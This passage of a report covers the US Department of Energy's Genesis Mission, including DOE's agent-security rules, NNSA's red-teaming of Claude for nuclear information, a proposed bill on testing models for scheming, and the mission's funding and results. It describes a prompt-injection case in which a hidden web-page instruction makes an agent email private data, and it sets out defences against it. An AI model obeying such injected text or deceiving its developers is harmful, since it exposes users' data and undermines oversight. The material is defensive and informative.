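DOE's *AI Security and Safety*, a web page for Genesis teams, gives twelve minimum rules for every team. DOE's published advice has no four-level scale. Like participants in the working meeting, DOE wants teams to start with the least capable system that will do the job, keep records and have an external way to stop an agent.

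DOE is stricter about human approval than the working meeting, which made review optional at level 1. Whatever the type of work, DOE wants a person to approve certain actions, including overwriting data, installing software, sending email and changing equipment settings. The approver must see the exact action, and requests should be rare enough for people to read them. Grisham's workflow diagram lacks this approval step.

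Several rules deal with agents that ignore or misunderstand instructions. Telling a model "never delete files" does not count as protection, so the computer system must block the deletion. For the furnace, engineers would set a maximum temperature in hardware or control software that the agent cannot alter, and test the workflow in simulation first.

DOE also warns against giving one agent the ability to read private data, take in untrusted material and send messages out. A web page could contain a hidden instruction that makes the agent email the private data to a stranger. Teams must remove one of the three abilities or put an enforced barrier or a person between them. Before sharing an agent, they must test whether such hidden instructions work, whether the agent can reach another project's data and whether it stops at its limits.

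In its guidance, DOE recommends giving agents their own limited identities where possible, which partly answers the earlier question of whether an agent may see everything its user may see. Limited identities would reduce the mosaic effect but not remove it.

DOE calls the page a "practical starting point" that does not replace each institution's own requirements. The page provides for no outside inspection or penalty. In its starting guide for users, DOE adds that an agent needs an owner, documented permissions, evidence from evaluation and known limitations, as well as a successful demonstration, before it is ready for reuse. Much of this advice is for grant-funded teams, and separate onboarding for NNSA was still rolling out.

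### The dual-use objection

Reliable and secure AI can still speed up dangerous research. Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in December 2025, used biology as their main example. A system that combines biological data, powerful models and robotic laboratories could help scientists develop drugs faster, but it could also make it easier to enhance a dangerous pathogen.

Federal biosafety rules were unfinished when the Genesis Mission began. A May 2025 executive order had called for a new policy on dual-use research, to replace a withdrawn one, and for revised screening of synthetic DNA orders. Two agencies had banned funding for gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but several other updates were incomplete. It was also unclear how rules for federally funded research would apply to a company that used a federal AI model in its own laboratory.

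The order's safeguards mainly control who can use the Platform and its data. They do little about a vetted user who asks for something dangerous or does not realise that a result is dangerous. DOE's guidance goes a little further by warning that outputs describing dual-use methods may need the same handling and review as restricted inputs, but this still depends on someone recognising such outputs.

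Sokhansanj and Arnold saw the Genesis Mission as a chance to update the rules before AI-run experiments became common. They did not oppose the mission and cited no case of misuse through it.

### Sandia's research on security and reliability

Sandia National Laboratories has relevant expertise in secure AI, which its page *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia* lists as one of three areas of work, along with scientific machine learning and the joint design of computers and software. The page mentions support for DOE's AI initiatives in general but not the evaluation of Genesis models.

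One security project lets the weapons laboratories train AI on data they cannot easily share. Siva Rajamanickam, who co-leads the Genesis infrastructure team, led a prototype in which Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained one language model together, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). In federated training, each site usually trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's parameters, which the sites then combine. This protects the original files, but the shared model could still reveal information from them, so it also needs protection and testing.

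Two of Sandia's Genesis projects, Agent Bayes and the flow-physics model, are relevant to reliability, but neither makes Sandia responsible for testing other teams' models. Microsoft also lists "secure AI enablement" at Sandia as part of its own Genesis work. Neither the projects nor Microsoft's account connects Sandia's research to the mission's formal evaluation programme.

### Testing commercial models for weapons risks

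DOE's most direct work on preventing harm is a separate effort to test commercial models. According to DOE's *AI* web page, the department, through NNSA, leads the government's testing of frontier models, the most capable ones, for nuclear and radiological risk. It also coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats. Companies need this help because they cannot easily check whether a model reveals nuclear secrets they do not know.

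NNSA's work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how this can be done. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones, and NNSA checked the results on hundreds of artificial prompts.

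The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas dangerous nuclear requests are rare in ordinary use. The test was therefore a better measure of whether the classifier caught harmful requests than of how often it would raise false alarms. Once in use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic cleared them by reviewing related conversations together. Anthropic thanks DOE's national laboratories for their help but does not name them.

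In November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), and DOE lists Sandia among the ten laboratories that joined. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members were to develop tests, assess risks together and run exercises in which experts try to make models misbehave. Their work was to include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. NIST does not describe Sandia's contribution, so its membership does not show which models, if any, Sandia's staff have tested.

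The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and still leads the taskforce. In May 2026 NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of commercial models, including some unreleased ones.

A newer order, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, gives DOE no specific role (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It calls for classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Companies may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security,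 such as protection from cyberattacks.

### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would add

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory AI testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require DOE to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days for any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion calculations per second, would take about 116 days to reach that number.

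The bill would require developers to take part in DOE testing and, on request, give DOE their code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. DOE would test for weapons risks, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving developers or operators. The tests would include attacks by skilled experts and, where feasible, independent assessments.

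The ban on release would apply only to developers that did not take part in the programme, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly in testing. DOE would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, and could propose licensing or even nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill covers AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, so it would probably not apply to a Genesis model that DOE kept inside its laboratories. It does not assign the testing to Sandia or any other laboratory. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, showed no action by June 2026 beyond referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day senators introduced the bill. A broader draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office also includes an "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

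## What had been delivered by December 2026?

By early December 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) had published its list of challenges, launched a shared cloud for AI research and selected 297 projects. The three weapons laboratories had also flown a test vehicle they had designed with AI. But most of the projects were only a few months old, and Congress was still deciding the mission's funding for fiscal year 2027.

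### The order's deadlines

Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, gave DOE six main deadlines in the first year. DOE did not clearly miss any of them, but only two led to something the public can see.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Send at least 20 challenges to the president's science adviser | Done, but perhaps late |
| 22 February | Identify available computing resources | Unconfirmed |
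| 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add outside data | Unconfirmed |
| 22 July | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unconfirmed |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability on one challenge | Probably met |
| 24 November | Report to the president on the first year | Unconfirmed |

DOE published the challenges on 12 February, as Zhang reported. This was 20 days after the deadline for sending the list to the White House, but DOE may have sent it before publishing it.

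The next three tasks were internal identification, planning and review, and the order did not require DOE to publish the results. The September 2026 version of the programme's main web page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), mentioned none of these tasks. The laboratories were clearly working on computing and data by then, but that doesn't show whether DOE finished each task on time.

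The August deadline required DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" that the Platform worked for one challenge, and only if it had the money. Two earlier events could count. In June NNSA (2026) called a flight test vehicle named Aires Tide the "first tangible demonstration of the platform", but work on it began before Trump signed the order. In July DOE launched the American Science Cloud, but the launch does not show that the service helped to solve a challenge.

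The annual report should be the best evidence of what the mission has achieved, because it must describe measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes. But it goes to the president, and the order does not require DOE to release it.

### The July 2026 summit

DOE held a Genesis Mission Summit on 22 July 2026. The main technical announcement was the American Science Cloud, which connects AI models, datasets and supercomputers across the laboratories. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, described it as one environment for researchers who would otherwise build separate AI systems, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

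GovCIO Media also reported that the first funding round gives 342 organisations access to the cloud. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives the same number for institutions taking part in the winning projects, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. It says award winners "will gain access" to the Platform, so 342 organisations are due to get access, but the number using it could be much lower.

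DOE selected 278 projects that day. Universities lead 168 of them, the laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals by early June, a record for the department. About one in 18 was selected. Selection only opens negotiations, and DOE can still withdraw before it pays anything.

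In October, DOE added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297, one more than the sum of the two announcements' figures.

Few of these teams can have results yet. Phase I teams must apply for Phase II funding by 17 December 2026, according to *The Genesis Mission*, NJIT's copy of the call for applications. Sandia's six teams will be working until at least April 2027, so the deadline falls about halfway through their work.

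Laboratory directors described some research at the summit. Savannah River is using AI to study the gases that escape when it turns nuclear waste into glass, which could reduce downtime. Oak Ridge is using AI and simulations to design fusion power plants. The directors reported no measured gain for either example.

### Money requested, appropriated and awarded

For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration requested $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that this was not a direct request for Genesis, although the office would support the mission and build AI supercomputers for it.

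Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would cap Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. Congress had not passed a final figure by late November, and a stopgap law kept DOE at 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

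| Type of money | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2027 request for the Office of AI and Quantum |
| Proposed in the Senate | Up to $467.8 million | Draft for fiscal 2027 |
| Appropriated | $265 million | July 2025 reconciliation law: $150 million for DOE's AI work and $115 million for NNSA |
| Awarded, December 2025 | Over $320 million | Mainly for building the Platform |
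| Awarded, July 2026 | Over $250 million | Research projects, from DOE's budget |
| Awarded, October 2026 | $159 million | New Phase II projects |
| Pledged by agencies | Over $5 billion | Research across about 15 agencies |
| Pledged by industry | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other support |

The July figure comes from AIP. The October figure comes from *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026), which also reports $96 million for early-career researchers. Some awards run for several years and depend on future budgets, so the table does not show what DOE has spent.

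The December and July awards alone total more than twice the $265 million in the reconciliation law. IFP explains that most of the money comes from DOE's regular annual budget, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, and from the laboratories' own research funds.

The two largest pledges are the hardest to value. Agencies can pledge only what Congress gives them, so the $5 billion is mostly a decision about how to use research budgets. The Defense Department, for example, told the summit that it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 funds. Industry's share includes services as well as cash. Google's $40 million consists of AI tokens and cloud credits, which may cost Google much less than that to provide.

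### Aires Tide: a test vehicle designed with AI

Aires Tide is the most concrete product of the Genesis Mission so far. It is a cone-shaped flight test vehicle with no warhead. Its sensors measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. NNSA announced it on 24 June 2026, and an 11-foot version went on display on the National Mall in Washington the next day.

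Sandia had a large part in developing the vehicle. Daniel Turner led the laboratory's work, and its staff assembled small versions, tested designs in wind tunnels and ran the drop tests. Los Alamos and Livermore supplied supercomputers, and Livermore also worked on the payload and simulations. The Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes weapon parts, printed the final metal version at a site that belongs to Sandia's manufacturing centre.

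The team used AI to design the vehicle's internal structure, to place sensors and power equipment, and to improve its resistance to heat and stress. Turner described the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. For a part that holds the payload, it works roughly like this:

1. An engineer states the goal, such as holding the payload in a certain place without letting it get too hot.
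2. The AI sends possible designs to the laboratories' simulation software.
3. It checks the results, compares them and runs more simulations.
4. It gives the engineer several options to choose from.

Engineers normally set up and compare these cases by hand, which Turner said could take up 99% of their time. The AI was a commercial model from OpenAI. NNSA's administrator said the laboratories ran it on classified computers with no connection to outside networks (Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*).

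The team designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, this would normally take about two years. Five months instead of 24 is about 4.8 times faster, but NNSA claims "seven times faster", so it may have used a different baseline or timed only part of the work.

NNSA and Sandia also say the vehicle cost 15 times less than one made by traditional methods. Turner said the team had data for such comparisons, but neither announcement gives a cost in dollars or separates the effect of AI from that of 3D printing. The printer made the body as seven nested pieces in less than six days, which would have saved time and money even if people had done all the design. A fair test of the AI would compare two teams with the same printer, only one of which used the model.

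In May, Sandia's staff dropped two smaller vehicles from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. NNSA called both tests successful, and the team recovered one vehicle. The tests showed that the design could be built, fly and carry working sensors, but not that it would survive the flight of a long-range missile. Even without air resistance, an object that falls from 32,000 feet reaches only about 440 metres per second, while an intercontinental missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometres per second and gets far hotter. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production.

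Turner said that one of the main difficulties was sharing design files among the laboratories, rather than the engineering. The Platform is supposed to solve this kind of problem, so Aires Tide is better evidence of the need for the Platform than of its success.

### The goal of doubling scientific productivity

DOE has described its headline goal in several ways. In insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), DOE wants twice the benefit from American "investments" in science and engineering. Gil applied it to research spending in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Both versions suggest a ratio:

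productivity = useful results ÷ money spent

This ratio would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to double in ten years. A laboratory that produces 100 useful results a year could meet the goal by producing 200 on the same budget. It could also meet the goal by producing the same 100 on half the budget, though few scientists would consider that a success.

Neither version of the goal defines a result or gives a starting value. Counting papers would be easy but misleading, because they take less effort to write with AI. Emmanuel Jeannot of the French research institute Inria warns in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that machine-generated work could overwhelm peer review. The time from a question to a confirmed answer would be a better measure, but it needs a reliable baseline. The two speedups claimed for Aires Tide show how much the choice of baseline matters.

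DOE would also need a comparison group. Scientists outside the mission use AI too, so productivity might rise without Genesis. DOE could follow the teams that narrowly missed an award and compare them with those that narrowly won.

Gil has given Axios other targets that are easier to check, including quantum computers by 2028 that aren't prone to errors, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

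Published test results for the mission's AI are harder to find than its targets. In September, DOE's main Genesis page listed challenges, partnerships and funding news, but no evaluation scores or safety tests. NNSA and Sandia reported flight tests of Aires Tide but did not say how often the AI proposed a bad design or whether anyone had tested the model for unsafe behaviour.

### Did Genesis take money from other research?

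In late 2025 DOE created one office for AI and quantum technology and another for fusion. The journalist Adrian Cho reported that scientists feared the new offices would take pieces from the Office of Science, which had a budget of $8.2 billion and is the country's largest funder of the physical sciences.

The most specific accusation is that DOE moved money from nuclear physics to Genesis. It comes from a company blog, which is weak evidence for such a large claim. Almeida (2026) wrote there that researchers at the national laboratories had learned in March of cuts of about a third to their programme budgets, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady.

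In a November interview with the American Institute of Physics, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He told Wilkinson that month that the mission was "limited by funding" and needed more investment from Congress.

IFP's account of the budget suggests why the two sides disagree. Giving an existing AI project the Genesis name takes no money from other scientists, but shrinking physics grants to pay for a new AI project does. DOE may have done both, and the totals for Genesis awards cannot show how much of each. Spending figures for each research programme before and after November 2025 would settle the question.

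The administration's 2027 budget request openly proposed cuts. It would have ended most funding for atmospheric and environmental research while adding money for the AI and quantum office, according to AIP. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research, not a substitute for other agencies' work.

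### Too many challenges

IFP supports the mission but thinks it has too many goals. The order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. Some challenges have clear targets, such as building nuclear reactors twice as fast, but others have no stated criteria for success. IFP wants DOE to choose a handful of challenges, set measurable outcomes and then ask Congress for more money.

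It also argues that the challenges conflict with the Platform. A project to clean up nuclear waste needs data and experts from a few sites, while a general research platform has to work for every laboratory. DOE may not have the money to do both well.

One argument for a broad list of challenges is that varied problems test the Platform more thoroughly. Another is that a laboratory or state that gains nothing from Genesis has little reason to support it. IFP accepts that a shorter list would cause friction in DOE and Congress, and suggests letting all laboratories compete for the remaining topics. DOE later lengthened the list instead, from 26 challenges to 33, when more agencies joined in July.

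### Whose priorities guide the research

Jeannot calls Genesis a geopolitical decision more than a scientific one, and argues that national security and industrial competition set its priorities and timetable. He also fears that institutions will train fewer young scientists if computers can do their work, which would leave fewer people able to notice when the AI is wrong. He does not oppose using AI in science, but wants institutions to deal with these problems while they introduce it.

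The order supports his main point by requiring DOE to update the challenges each year in line with the administration's research priorities. Williams, the head of NNSA, is equally direct about the military aim. He wants to be able to produce tailored nuclear weapons quickly, and argues that this would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own. Rivals could also respond by speeding up their own programmes, a risk he plays down by calling the competition a "capabilities race" and not an arms race.

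Scientists still have some influence. IFP found that the original 26 challenges drew largely on research already under way at the laboratories, and universities lead most of the projects selected in July. Scientists can choose how to study a problem, but the government decides which problems are on the list. Government control over the choice of problems is not new for Sandia, where weapons work has always come first, but it is a bigger change for university groups that used to propose their own questions.
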